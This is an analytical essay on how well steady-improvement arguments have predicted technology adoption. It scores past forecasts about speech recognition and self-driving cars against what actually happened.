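# How well "it keeps getting better" has predicted when technologies are adopted

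## The argument from steady improvement, and how to score it

Technology forecasters try to predict what machines will be able to do, by when, and when people will adopt them. Government agencies and research institutes have published forecasts since at least the 1960s, and entrepreneurs and journalists make them every week. Many forecasters argue that because a technology gets better every year and never gets worse, it will soon replace what people use now. This is the directional trend argument. People have made it about speech recognition, self-driving cars, virtual reality, video on personal computers, solar power and the reading of medical scans. They now make it about generative AI, which produces text, images and video on request.

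The argument now often appears as a slogan, "this is the worst it will ever be". The phrase seems to belong to nobody, but Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, probably did most to put it in front of managers. The last of the four rules in his book *Co-Intelligence*, as Stanford Seed (2024) reported them, is "Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use". In Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called GPT-4, then the company's best model, "the dumbest model any of you will ever, ever have to use again". Lenny's Newsletter reported that Kevin Weil, also of OpenAI, advised companies to build for abilities that are only just emerging, because the models will improve so fast. The idea has also reached the popular press. TweakTown's *This viral AI-generated beer commercial is nightmare fuel you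 need to see* described a clip in which beer glasses turned into cans and faces into other faces, and added that the quality of such videos would never be worse.

The slogan is sensible advice, since someone who found a tool useless last year should try it again. Mollick also cautioned in the same Stanford Seed interview that nobody knows how good AI will get or how long systems will take to change. The slogan becomes a forecast only when somebody adds a date and names what the technology will displace.

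### The premises

Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. The technology has improved steadily and has not got worse.
2. It will go on improving.
3. At some level of performance it will be better, for a given use, than what people use now.
4. It will reach that level by about a certain year.
5. When it does, people will switch.

Conclusion: the technology will displace the present way of doing things by about that year.

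People who make the argument spend nearly all their effort on the claims about past and future improvement, usually with a chart. Those claims tend to be true, but they are averages over many skills. Fogarty (2026), in *Is AI getting worse at writing?*, reported that Y Combinator, the start-up investor, thinks AI writing has been getting worse, during a period when AI improved quickly at almost everything else. Even if the improvement claims are true, the date in premise 4 and the switch in premise 5 do not follow from them.

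Predicting an adoption date requires two more numbers. One is the rate of improvement, which comes from the capability trend (the measured change over time in what the technology can do, such as its error rate or cost per unit). The other is the threshold, the level of performance, reliability or price at which the technology becomes good enough for a particular use.

Suppose a technology's errors must fall 1,000-fold before it can be put to some use. If errors halve every *h* years, a *k*-fold reduction takes *h* × log₂(*k*) years. The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is just under ten, so errors must halve about ten times. That takes about 20 years if they halve every two years, and about 40 if they halve every four. In both cases, it is true every year that the technology is the worst it will ever be, so a forecaster can't use that claim to choose between the two dates.

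Worse, a quantity can improve forever without reaching a given level. If a system's error rate starts at 10% and closes half the remaining distance to 1% every two years, it will keep falling but never reach 0.5%.

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, describes a trend he used to show sponsors to impress them. It tracked how much storage an iPod costing $400 or less had: 10 gigabytes in 2002, 20 in 2003, 40 in 2004, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. Doubling every year from there would give 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the top iPhone that year had 256. Storage did increase, but the extrapolation was too high by a factor of about 600. Brooks's explanation is that growth stopped because devices could already hold any reasonable person's music, photos and videos, not because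 engineers had reached a technical limit.

The argument also leaves out how many people want the result and who can refuse it. A technology may meet the threshold in a year when few of its possible users have any reason to change, so it helps to separate two dates. The capability date is the year in which a technology first meets the threshold for a stated use. The adoption date is the year in which a stated share of possible users use it.

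Several things can delay adoption even as a technology improves. Buyers have costs, habits and equipment they have already paid for, so they take time to get from a usable product to wide use. This delay is called the diffusion lag. Some technologies also need a complement, something else that must exist first, as online video needed bandwidth. Other decisions do not belong to the user. Law, licensing, liability, payment rules, contracts and professional bodies can each hold a technology back, which is called institutional friction. A licensing board that declines a product can delay every sale in the country, not just one household's purchase.

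The lag for physical equipment can be very long. In the MIT Technology Review essay, Brooks gives the example of the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs factory machinery. Manufacturers introduced it in 1968 to replace electromechanical relays. Half a century later, engineers in new factories were still programming it as though it were a rack of relays, even though better software had existed throughout. One large manufacturer told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years.

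### The first-step fallacy

The oldest objection to the argument is that steady improvement may not lead to the goal at all. It comes from machine translation, where researchers in the 1950s had quick early successes and soon wrote programs whose output an intelligent reader could make sense of. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) gave a section of *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* to the "unreasonableness" of aiming at fully automatic, high-quality translation. He held that the gap between readable output and good translation was still enormous, and that the problems already solved were the easy ones while the "few" that remained were the hard ones.

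Bar-Hillel called the mistake the first-step fallacy, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term to criticize artificial intelligence in general. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Dreyfus's definition of it as the belief that researchers have been inching along a continuum with AI at its end, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

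The logical point is sound. A climber who measures height above the ground will record steady gains all the way up a tree, but those gains don't show whether anyone can build a rocket. Dreyfus made the same point when he argued that calling something a first step already assumes the last step will succeed. The directional trend argument therefore requires the chart to measure the same thing as the threshold. A falling error rate on easy cases may be a poor guide to when the technology will handle hard ones.

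But the objection has been a poor forecast. In the 1960s Dreyfus classified intelligent activities by how well digital computers could ever handle them. He considered understanding natural language hopeless for computers, and thought they could handle chess and Go only to a small extent. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the best Go players in 2016. In 2021 Mitchell, who is sympathetic to Dreyfus, listed translation between hundreds of languages among the things that had turned out relatively easy for machines. Language models have gone far beyond that since.

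Dreyfus has a partial defence. He compared the early researchers to alchemists, and granted that people did eventually turn lead into gold, after they gave up alchemy and worked on the atomic nucleus. AI similarly succeeded by changing methods, from the hand-written rules whose progress Dreyfus was criticising to neural networks with many layers, trained on very large amounts of data. He was right to doubt the rules, but the networks run on the digital computers that he thought unsuited to the job. The trend in the old method could not have shown when the new one would arrive, and the old method's weakness was no reason to think that nothing would.

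### Right about what, wrong about when

Defenders of technological optimism have an answer ready for cases like this. The visionaries were right, they say, and merely early.

The fullest version of this argument is in *Timing Technology*, an essay by the pseudonymous independent writer Gwern. It begins with Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab, a research group whose members expected a world of broadband and pocket-sized computers. Gwern found their expectations remarkably accurate and was struck by how few of the people in the book got rich from them. Each was a few years too early or too late, and other people made the money. Investors in Pets.com, which sold pet food online around 2000, believed that Americans would spend a lot of money that way. Its shares fell to roughly zero, but Americans eventually did, and a later company, Chewy, went public in 2019 with billions in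 revenue.

Smartphones show how hard it is to predict when a technology will be adopted, even when adoption is near. Gwern quotes a 2013 interview whose subject expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and "was disappointed over and over again" until adoption suddenly shot up. The interviewee summed up the difficulty well by saying that it is possible to draw lines on a graph without knowing the constraints.

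Steven Schnaars's *Megamistakes* (1989), a sceptical study of failed forecasts, mostly for new products, reached a similar conclusion. It traced many of the failures to two habits. Forecasters extended curves of price and performance without asking what stood in the way, and they considered what was possible rather than what customers wanted enough to pay for. These habits correspond closely to errors in the capability date and the adoption date, respectively. Even successful products such as microwave ovens and video recorders, which both came to market shortly after the Second World War, took more than twenty years to catch on. In the late 1960s, when microwave ovens seemed about to take off, consumer advocates noted that they leaked radiation if dropped from a great height. The press reported the leaks without mentioning the height, and households went on cooking the old way for some years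 more, a delay that could not have been predicted from a chart of oven prices.

Some of the products on Schnaars's list of failures, such as the picture phone and the telephone with a computer in it, did arrive after 1989, which supports the defence. He also conceded one large exception, computers, where even boastful forecasts had tended to come true. He attributed this to consistent change in one direction, which kept prices falling and the market widening. Although Schnaars was a critic, this is the best support for the directional trend argument in the older literature. Computing may have been special because so many different firms could use a cheaper chip, often without consumers having to change a habit.

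Without a time limit, "right but early" can excuse any forecast, because a forecast with no date can never be proved wrong. It also draws on a biased memory, as Gwern acknowledges, since people remember the ideas that eventually worked and forget the rest. How much an error in timing matters depends on who is using the forecast. A pension fund planning for the middle of the century can tolerate a ten-year miss, but the same miss would bankrupt a start-up and badly mislead a student choosing a profession.

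Benedict Evans's *Not even wrong* (2020) takes a position between the two camps. Evans, a technology analyst, observes that people dismissed aircraft, cars and personal computers as toys, but that many other things that looked like toys stayed toys. So neither "it doesn't work" nor the reply "people always say that" predicts whether a technology will succeed. A forecaster needs a theory of why the technology will get better and why people will change what they do.

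Evans compares two flying machines. The Wright brothers' Flyer managed about 200 metres, and the Bell Rocket Belt, a jet pack of the early 1960s, stayed up for 21 seconds. The Flyer had a clear path to improvement, and six years later Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. The Rocket Belt burned almost a litre of fuel a second, so the pilot would have had to carry nearly two tonnes of it to fly for half an hour. Engineers could calculate this in 1962. Evans also allows for technologies that have a path to improvement but are best revisited in 20 years, and for those whose missing part arrives unexpectedly. In the late nineteenth century, Hiram Maxim believed that he had solved everything about flight except the engine, and somebody else's internal combustion engine later solved that. Few technologies have a limit as plain as the Rocket Belt's, and a good theory of why something will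 improve may not include a date. But such a theory can be proved wrong, unlike the bare claim that "it keeps getting better".

### Four questions and a margin of error

Anyone scoring a forecast of this kind should check four things: whether the technology kept improving, whether the capability date was right, whether the adoption date was right, and whether the disruption took the form the forecaster described. Disruption here means a large loss of users, revenue or jobs by the older way of doing things.

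It is easy to forget to check whether a technology was adopted for the use and in the form that people predicted. The American military began launching its Global Positioning System satellites in 1978 to deliver munitions precisely, and first used them for that purpose in the 1991 Gulf War. Later uses, such as synchronising the electrical grid and recording which side of the street a runner was on, were not part of the plan. Brooks told this story in MIT Technology Review to illustrate the futurist Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Picture phones are a milder case. Video calling was adopted, but as one feature of a general-purpose pocket computer rather than as the telephone companies' next kind of telephone.

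*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined the "signed temporal forecast error", or more plainly the signed timing error, as the year an event happened minus the year forecast for it. The error is positive when the event came later than forecast and negative when it came sooner. For example, a technology forecast for 1990 that emerged in 1987 has an error of −3 years.

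Mullins also had to decide when a forecast counted as a success, and chose a margin of 30% of the forecast horizon, the time between making the forecast and the year it names. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 has a ten-year horizon, so it succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. Where the forecaster gave a range of years, Mullins counted the forecast as a success if the event fell within that range, and measured the error from its midpoint. The 30% margin is a convention, and it allows larger errors in longer forecasts. A 30-year forecast can miss by nine years and still succeed, while a two-year forecast can miss by only about seven months.

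The wording of a forecast determines whether to score it against the date a technology first exists or the date it becomes common. In Mullins's illustration, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, since somebody had built one by then, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by 2010 did not. Enthusiasts easily switch between the two claims, so a scorer has to settle which one the forecaster meant before looking up what happened.

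In the earlier example, a forecast can pass the 30% rule with a much larger mistake about the threshold than about the halving time. The forecaster who expects errors to halve every two years puts the threshold 20 years off, and succeeds if it arrives between year 14 and year 26. Waiting time is proportional to halving time, so the true halving time has to be between 1.4 and 2.6 years. If it is three years, the threshold arrives in year 30 and the forecast fails with an error of +10 years. But 26 years is enough for 13 halvings, which reduce errors about 8,000-fold, so the error rate needed could be eight times lower than the forecaster assumed and the forecast would still pass.

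Even a perfect capability forecast can fail to predict when a technology is adopted. Suppose the technology meets the threshold in year 20, as predicted, but buyers replace their old machines only when they wear out, after 15 years of service. If the machines in use are of all ages, half the buyers will have switched by about the middle of year 28. The prediction "in 20 years most people will be using this" is then off by seven and a half years and outside the margin, even though every buyer chose the new machine when the old one wore out and nobody with the power to refuse it did so.

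If a forecast event has not happened by the time of scoring, the scorer knows only its minimum timing error. A forecast for 2020 that is still unfulfilled at the end of 2026 is at least six years late, and the error grows until the event occurs. If the event never occurs, the error has no final value, and the scorer can only record a failure once the margin has run out.

The choice of which forecasts to score also affects the result. Self-driving cars, virtual reality and the replacement of radiologists became standard examples of technological hype partly because they disappointed, while forecasts that come true on schedule get less attention. These cases can show in detail how a prediction goes wrong, but counting them would exaggerate how often predictions do. In the much wider set of long-range forecasts that Mullins scored, which covered economics and population as well as technology,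 events were as likely to come early as late.

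## Speech recognition

Speech recognition software turns spoken words into text. It is a good first test of the directional trend argument because researchers have measured its errors on similar recordings since the 1990s, and two famous technologists predicted what it would do and when.

Ray Kurzweil started a company in 1982 to build a word processor that took dictation. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil (1999) wrote that personal computers had just become fast enough to recognise continuous speech, and that he was dictating the rest of the book at about 100 words a minute. In his description of 2009, "the majority of text is created using continuous speech recognition", and the software is far more accurate than human transcribers, although people still use keyboards. He therefore gave the same year for both the capability and its adoption.

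In October 2010, Kurzweil graded his own predictions in the Kurzweil Library's *How My Predictions Are Faring* and rated the dictation forecast "partially correct". He conceded that people did not dictate most text, but argued that phones had only just become able to handle a large vocabulary, and pointed to Dragon Dictation, a free iPhone app that had become a hit within days in December 2009. He graded generously, passing his forecast that most portable computers would lack keyboards by counting music players and cameras as computers. He gave his predictions for 2009 an overall score of 86%, while Luu, who graded a list of his predictions from Wikipedia, gave them 7%.

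Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates predicted the arrival of speech recognition for more than twenty years. In January 1987 he expected highly advanced voice recognition by 2007, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *1987 Predictions From Bill Gates*. In his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*, excerpted in Elon University's database of predictions, he wrote that computers could already follow a few set commands, such as "Call my sister", and would be able to decipher arbitrary sentences within ten years.

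Gates (1997), in *Remarks by Bill Gates*, told a business conference that nobody would recognise the PC of five years later, "because speech will have come into the interface". In the same talk he called progress on speech and handwriting disappointing, because the demonstrations had been great ten years earlier but nobody had put a good system together. In March 2004 he expected "speech being in every device" within ten years, according to Hellweg (2004) in *Microsoft's power of speech*. That same month, in eWeek's *Gates Launches Microsofts Speech Server* (2004), he acknowledged that people had seen a lot of optimism and were wondering when speech would become mainstream. About a year later, IT World Canada reported that he thought spoken instructions to PCs would be mainstream in three to four years. In February 2008 he predicted that people would discard their keyboards for touchscreens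 and voice within five years, according to Speech Technology's *Bill Opens the Gates for Speech*.

By 2005, people were joking about the forecasts. Tilkov (2005), in *See BillG follow the DRY Principle*, relayed a tally by Matthew Thomas, who had collected Gates's claims since 1997 and found 18 predicted dates, from 2001 to 2015. Seven of them were 2005 or earlier.

The joke about Gates's speech predictions is a little unfair. Techdirt's *Bill Gates Still Believes Speech Will Replace Keyboards* (2008) treated them as one failed prediction, but in the October 1997 sentence it quoted, Gates predicted that speech would join the keyboard and mouse as "a standard part of the interface". That is a much weaker claim than replacement, and much easier to fulfil. Gates moved between the two claims over the years.

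### Counting the errors

The standard measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, which is the number of mistakes in its transcript divided by the number of words spoken. The mistakes counted are substitutions (a wrong word), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word).

Suppose someone says the ten words "please send the signed report to Anna before noon today" and the software writes "please send the signed resort to an Anna before today". It has substituted "resort" for "report", inserted "an" and deleted "noon". Three errors in ten words is a word error rate of 30%. Every word counts the same, so omitting "noon" raises the rate as much as omitting an "um" would, although the missing "noon" may matter more to Anna. Writers who speak of "80% accuracy" usually mean a word error rate of about 20%.

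For conversational speech, researchers have mostly quoted the error rate on Switchboard, a collection of American telephone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) report in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* that a high-performance system had an error rate of 43% in 1995. Cambridge University reached 19.3% in 2000, and IBM 15.2% in 2004. The test recordings were not always the same, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

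Error rates halved about every four and a third years between 1995 and 2000. Between 2000 and 2004 they fell so slowly that halving would have taken more than eleven years. Microsoft later measured professional transcribers' error rate on Switchboard at 5.9%. If the faster trend had continued from 2000, software would have reached that rate in 2007, so Kurzweil's prediction of 2009 looks sensible given the evidence he had. Extending the slower trend from 2004 gives 2020. Microsoft announced in 2016 that its software had reached the transcribers' rate.

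### The obituary

In *Rest in Peas* (May 2010), the writer Robert Fortner declared speech recognition dead. He argued that accuracy on conversational speech had stuck at 80% in 2001, while people managed up to 98%, and that adding data or computing power made no difference. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had checked again in 2006 and found the same. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had moved its money elsewhere, and the American standards institute, NIST, had stopped testing software on conversation.

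Fortner also proposed a reason for the plateau. The software of the time used the sounds and a large amount of text to guess the most likely words. But by one estimate English allows 10⁵⁷⁰ sentences, so even Google's collection of a trillion words covered almost none of what people might say. The software also tended to replace rare words that carried the meaning with common ones that sounded similar. Attempts to teach computers grammar and the meanings of words had stalled too. Speech recognition now seemed to require artificial intelligence, which researchers had once hoped it would lead to.

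Within days, a 2010 post on the economics blog EconLog used the essay against Kurzweil. *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, a reply in the trade magazine Speech Technology, called the essay poorly informed and compared it to pronouncing aeronautical engineering dead because airliners cannot exceed 1,000 miles an hour. The comparison is a fair defence of imperfect speech recognition as a useful product, but it gives no reason to expect the technology to improve.

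IBM had already reached an error rate of 15.2% in 2004, below the roughly 20% that Fortner took to be the limit. Speech recognition improved almost at once after his claim. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft showed that neural networks with many layers identified speech sounds far more accurately than the older statistical models. One of their systems had an error rate of 13.1% on Switchboard. By 2015, according to Saon and colleagues, several laboratories could easily reach 12–14% with much simpler systems than IBM had needed in 2004, and IBM was down to 8.0%.

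More data had stopped helping the old method, but it did help the new ones. IBM trained its 2015 system on nearly 2,000 hours of telephone calls, and its researchers listed larger models and more data first among the reasons for its success. In *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, the speech researcher Awni Hannun attributes the progress of 2010–2020 to exponential growth in computing power and data. Fortner was closer to the truth about language, because IBM's most valuable single improvement in 2015 was a better model of which words follow which. But the new models learned this from text, without anyone writing down the rules of grammar.

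Enthusiasts such as Kurzweil assumed that a period of fast improvement would continue, and Fortner made the same mistake with a plateau. Fortner was arguably less careful, since a nine-year plateau is weak evidence of a permanent one. His essay gave no date, so there is no timing error to measure, but events contradicted it within about a year.

### As good as a person

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) announced in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that Microsoft's software had matched professional transcribers. In the paper's February 2017 revision, the software's error rate on Switchboard was 5.8% and the professionals' was 5.9%. On CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives, the figures were 11.0% and 11.3%.

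The claim depends on the human error rate, for which nobody had a good figure. For years researchers had cited 4%, which Xiong and colleagues traced back to a "personal communication" with no data behind it that they could find. To measure the rate themselves, they used a commercial firm that transcribed recordings for Microsoft every week, and one week they included the test calls without saying so. One transcriber typed each call from scratch, and a second listened again and corrected the text. Both heard the same short clips as the software, with one speaker at a time. The resulting figure, 5.9%, is therefore the error rate of professionals doing routine work without knowing they are being tested.

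IBM's researchers thought that Microsoft's estimate of the human error rate on Switchboard looked high. They ran their own test, in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), and concluded that software could match people on Switchboard but had not yet done so, and that parity on CallHome was a "distant dream". *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) explains that IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment and took an active part in it, and that IBM used the best transcriber's score. This lowered the estimate of the human error rate on Switchboard to 5.1%, which *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) compares with Microsoft's 5.9%. IBM's software was 0.4 percentage points worse than its best transcriber on Switchboard and 3.5 points worse on CallHome.

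The two companies' programs were about equally good on Switchboard. The companies disagreed about whether software had matched humans mainly because they had compared their programs with different people. Earlier measurements of human error rates on a similar test, which Xiong and colleagues also cite, ranged from 4.1–4.5% for extremely careful transcription to 9.6% for quick transcription. By 2015 software made fewer errors than the quick transcribers, but in 2017 it still made more than the extremely careful ones.

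Error rates kept falling. The best published result by 2022 was 4.3%, according to *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022). But the researchers who achieved it acknowledged that most of the test speakers also appeared in the training data and that they had tuned their system on the test itself. By then, Switchboard scores partly reflected a laboratory's familiarity with the benchmark.

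One forecast worked well. In 2015 Saon and colleagues, "extrapolating from historical trends", said that software could reach human accuracy on Switchboard within the next decade. It did so years early by either company's measurement of human accuracy, though in 2022 its error rate was still slightly above the older 4% estimate of human error. The forecast was about a measured error rate on a narrow task, and it came from people who knew why that rate was falling. It made no claim about what people would do with the software.

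### Why people went on typing

If accuracy had been the only obstacle, dictation should have replaced most typing in the late 2010s. Suppose someone speaks at 100 words a minute and takes ten seconds to notice and fix each error. At an error rate of 20%, 100 words take one minute to say and 200 seconds to correct, which is about 23 words a minute overall. At 5%, the overall speed is about 55 words a minute. Dictation becomes faster than typing at 40 words a minute once the error rate falls below 9%.

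Those numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that by about 2015 dictation was already faster than typing for many people on clean recordings. Most of those people continued to type.

Part of the explanation is in Kurzweil's own book. He could talk to his computer at 100 words a minute, but he admitted that he wrote more slowly than that, "since I change my mind a lot". Most of the time spent writing anything difficult goes into deciding what to say and then changing it, so someone who finishes ten good words a minute gains little from entering them faster.

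Speech is also clumsiest for changing text. Dan Miller, an analyst quoted by IT World Canada, said that switching between dictating words and giving commands "has always driven people nuts". A cough or background noise added errors, and only "stalwarts" would put up with the procedure for fixing them. Alex Acero, who ran language research at Microsoft, was franker than his chairman in the same article. He said that the keyboard was a very good way to enter data and that dictation at a desk would probably be one of the last uses of speech to go mainstream.

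Dictation also affects people nearby. One of Tilkov's readers, who experimented with speech recognition on a home computer in 1981, concluded even then that it would never take hold in cubicle offices because the babble would be unbearable. Techdirt added that typing keeps people within earshot from knowing what someone writes. A commenter there correctly replied that offices had been full of talk before email, so noise alone might not have stopped a tool that people badly wanted. Privacy is harder to get around, because people nearby can overhear dictation however accurate the software is.

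Finally, real rooms differ from test recordings. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* partly attributes the gap between the two sets of calls to the training data, which consisted almost entirely of conversations like those in Switchboard. Software trained on conversations between strangers did much worse on calls between family members, while expert transcribers lost less accuracy. Speech picked up by a laptop microphone in a kitchen differs even more from the training data. In 2008 Daniel Hong, an analyst at Datamonitor, told Speech Technology that software still had to cope better with background noise and poor microphones. He also doubted that anyone who had a keyboard and could type would speak their searches instead, which better microphones would not change.

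### Where speech did spread

Speech recognition succeeded where typing was difficult or where somebody was already talking. Often it succeeded long before it matched a human transcriber.

Speech recognition was adopted early on telephone lines, where a caller who can only say a few things is easy to understand. Even *Rest in Peas* acknowledged that saying "one" into a phone worked about as well as pressing the button. By about 2005, 42% of organisations used speech recognition in their call centres or planned to, according to a survey by Genesys, which supplied call-centre technology and had an interest in the result. By 2008 Ford was installing a Microsoft system in some cars that let drivers, whose hands and eyes are busy, choose music and make calls by voice.

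Medicine shows most clearly how the accuracy needed for adoption depends on the use. Acero told IT World Canada that dictation software was already widespread among doctors and lawyers by the mid-2000s, and that about 90% accuracy was good enough when the software knew the vocabulary and the context. That is a word error rate of around 10%, well above the rate Microsoft announced in 2016. But doctors and lawyers had long dictated into tape recorders for somebody else to type up, so they were used to composing aloud, and they usually had a private room. The software could save them the typist's fee and the wait for the transcript without changing their habits, though it put typists' jobs at risk.

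Since about 2023, many clinics have adopted AI scribes, which transcribe the conversation between doctor and patient and use a language model to draft a note for the doctor to correct. Transcription was probably not the main obstacle by then. Scribes also needed software that could turn a rambling consultation into an orderly record, and that came from a different branch of AI.

Speech recognition had its largest success on phones. Jim Larson, a consultant, told Speech Technology in 2008 that keypads were getting so small that "you have to put your finger in a pencil sharpener to hit the buttons". Tellme, Microsoft's voice search company, said it was already handling ten billion requests a year. Dragon Dictation arrived in December 2009, and Siri, a spoken assistant that Apple soon bought, in February 2010. The apps spread the technology and also improved it. Scientific American reported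 that Nuance, which made Dragon Dictation, kept the millions of speech samples that users sent to its servers and could test new software against those voices and accents. Fortner wrote his obituary for speech recognition three months after Siri's launch, when this data was just beginning to come in.

Scientific American's *When Will Speech-Recognition Software Finally Be Good Enough?* describes how Matt Thompson, then at National Public Radio, forecast in 2010 that automatic transcription would become "fast, free, and decent" at some point in the near future, an event he called the "Speakularity". Phones and video-call programs now transcribe speech at no extra charge, and journalists use such transcripts routinely, so Thompson's forecast proved better than Fortner's from the same year. It required only that transcription become cheap and tolerable, not that software match a person or that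 people give up their keyboards. Its only real omission was a date.

### The forecasts scored

The answer to the first of the four questions, whether the technology kept improving, is yes for every forecast here, though progress was slow for most of the 2000s. The table covers the other three questions, with Microsoft's 2016 result as the test of human-level accuracy.

| Forecast | Due | Capability | Adoption | Form |
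|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, 1995: computers decipher any sentence | 2005 | About 11 years late | No forecast | No forecast |
| Gates, 1997: speech in the PC's interface | 2002 | On time | Few people used it | An addition to the keyboard, as he said |
| Kurzweil, 1999: most text dictated, by software better than people | 2009 | At least 7 years late | At least 17 years late | Wrong so far |
| Gates, 2004: speech in every device | 2014 | On time for phones | On time for phones | Broadly right |
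| Gates, 2008: touch and voice replace keyboards | 2013 | On time for touch | On phones, but not at desks | Half right |

Even the more favourable part of Kurzweil's forecast falls well outside the 30% margin. The adoption part is still unresolved. Nobody seems to publish regular figures on how much text people dictate, but nothing suggests that the share is close to half.

Gates's forecasts were most accurate when he said only that speech recognition would be available, and least accurate when he said what people would give up for it. His 1997 forecast came true on schedule but made little difference, because most customers ignored the speech recognition that Microsoft built into its products in the early 2000s. His 2008 forecast came true in a form he had only partly described. Within five years, touchscreens had replaced the physical keys on most new smartphones, but people still usually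 wrote by typing on an on-screen keyboard.

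## Self-driving cars

Most forecasters of self-driving cars were right that the cars were improving fast on ordinary roads, but they misjudged how reliable the cars had to become and how long companies would then need to deploy them in many cities. A car has to be far more reliable than a dictation program before people can stop supervising it, because a user can fix a wrong word in a few seconds but nobody can undo a collision with a pedestrian.

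Engineers grade automated driving by levels. A Level 2 car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver within certain limits, such as one part of a city or dry weather. A Level 5 car needs no driver anywhere. Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, warned the industry that "We are not even close" to Level 5, according to Quartz's *The past, present, and future of self-driving cars*. No company claims to have reached Level 5 yet, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Several companies do run robotaxis, which are Level 4 taxis with nobody in the driver's seat.

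### The promises of 2012 to 2017

In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, promised that self-driving cars would be available to everyone within five years. In 2015 Google expected to have a finished product in another five years. MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* cited both forecasts in 2016 and noted that predictions kept putting the cars "five years" away. It still said 2021 might be realistic, because Ford and BMW had just named that year, and carmakers knew how to run a production line and had the most to lose if things went wrong.

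John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, made a bolder forecast the same year. IBTimes UK's *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars* reports that he expected autonomous cars to provide most Lyft rides within five years and private car ownership to end by 2025, particularly in American cities. General Motors, which owned the self-driving company Cruise, told investors in November 2017 that it would run driverless taxis in big cities in 2019.

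| Forecast | Due | What happened | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: self-driving cars for everyone | 2017 | Google's project, now called Waymo, opened a driverless service in part of the Phoenix area in 2020 | +3 years for a first service, at least +9 for everyone |
| Ford, 2016: a commercial fleet without steering wheels | 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI, their self-driving company, in 2022 | At least +5 years |
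| BMW, 2016: a fully autonomous car, the iNext | 2021 | BMW sold it as the iX, which needs a driver | At least +5 years |
| Zimmer, 2016: most Lyft rides in autonomous cars | 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021, and human drivers still provide nearly all its rides | At least +5 years |
| Zimmer, 2016: the end of private cars in big cities | 2025 | No sign of it | At least +1 year |
| General Motors, 2017: driverless taxis in big cities | 2019 | Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022, and GM closed it in 2024 | +3 years |

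Most of the forecasts in this table named a date only two to five years away, which left little room for error. Under the 30% rule, a five-year forecast may miss by a year and a half. Only Zimmer's forecast about car ownership could still count as correct, because its nine-year horizon gives it until late 2027. Few people, if any, expect city-dwellers to give up their cars by then.

The reasoning about carmakers also failed. The hard part was developing software that could cope with whatever happens on a street, and a century of manufacturing experience gave carmakers no advantage in that. Waymo did not need to build its own vehicles because it could buy Jaguars.

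Zimmer also wrongly predicted how self-driving services would expand. He expected cars that could follow any route at up to 25 miles an hour by 2018, and full autonomy a few years later. Waymo instead offered ordinary city speeds in a small area and then added areas one at a time. A company that expands this way can have an excellent product that most people cannot use. Brooks also points out that people originally imagined a family car that would drive its owner anywhere, whereas "self-driving car" now usually means a taxi service.

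### Elon Musk's moving date

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, made at least 37 dated forecasts about self-driving Teslas between September 2013 and January 2026, enough to score as a series. The choice of which remarks to include changes the exact number but not the pattern.

Three of Musk's predictions came true. In June 2025 a Tesla drove itself about 15 miles from the Austin factory to a buyer's home, as Musk had said it would. He also twice predicted that Tesla would start building the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, in 2026, and it did. Three more came partly true. The Austin robotaxi service, for example, opened in June 2025 as promised, but with an employee in the front passenger seat to stop the car in an emergency.

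Twenty-eight of the predictions failed. The remaining three have deadlines at the end of December 2026 and will almost certainly fail. In one of them, Musk expected millions of Teslas to be driving themselves in the second half of the year, but by 4 December Tesla had registered fewer than 2,000 robotaxis in Texas, its main market.

The median forecast in the series looked 11 months ahead, if a forecast for a given year falls due in December. In the first nine, made up to October 2016, Musk typically allowed himself about three years. In the ten he made from 2019 to 2023, he usually allowed seven or eight months. The horizon got shorter while the date kept moving:

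| Forecast made | What Teslas would do | Due |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Drive with complete autonomy | 2017 |
| May 2017 | Let the driver sleep at the wheel | 2019 |
| November 2018 | Drive themselves as a general solution | 2019 |
| July 2020 | Have the basic functions of Level 5 | 2020 |
| January 2021 | Drive more reliably than a human | 2021 |
| July 2023 | Reach Level 4 or 5 | 2023 |
| October 2024 | Drive unsupervised in Texas and California | 2025 |
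| December 2026 | Drive unsupervised everywhere on Earth | 2027 |

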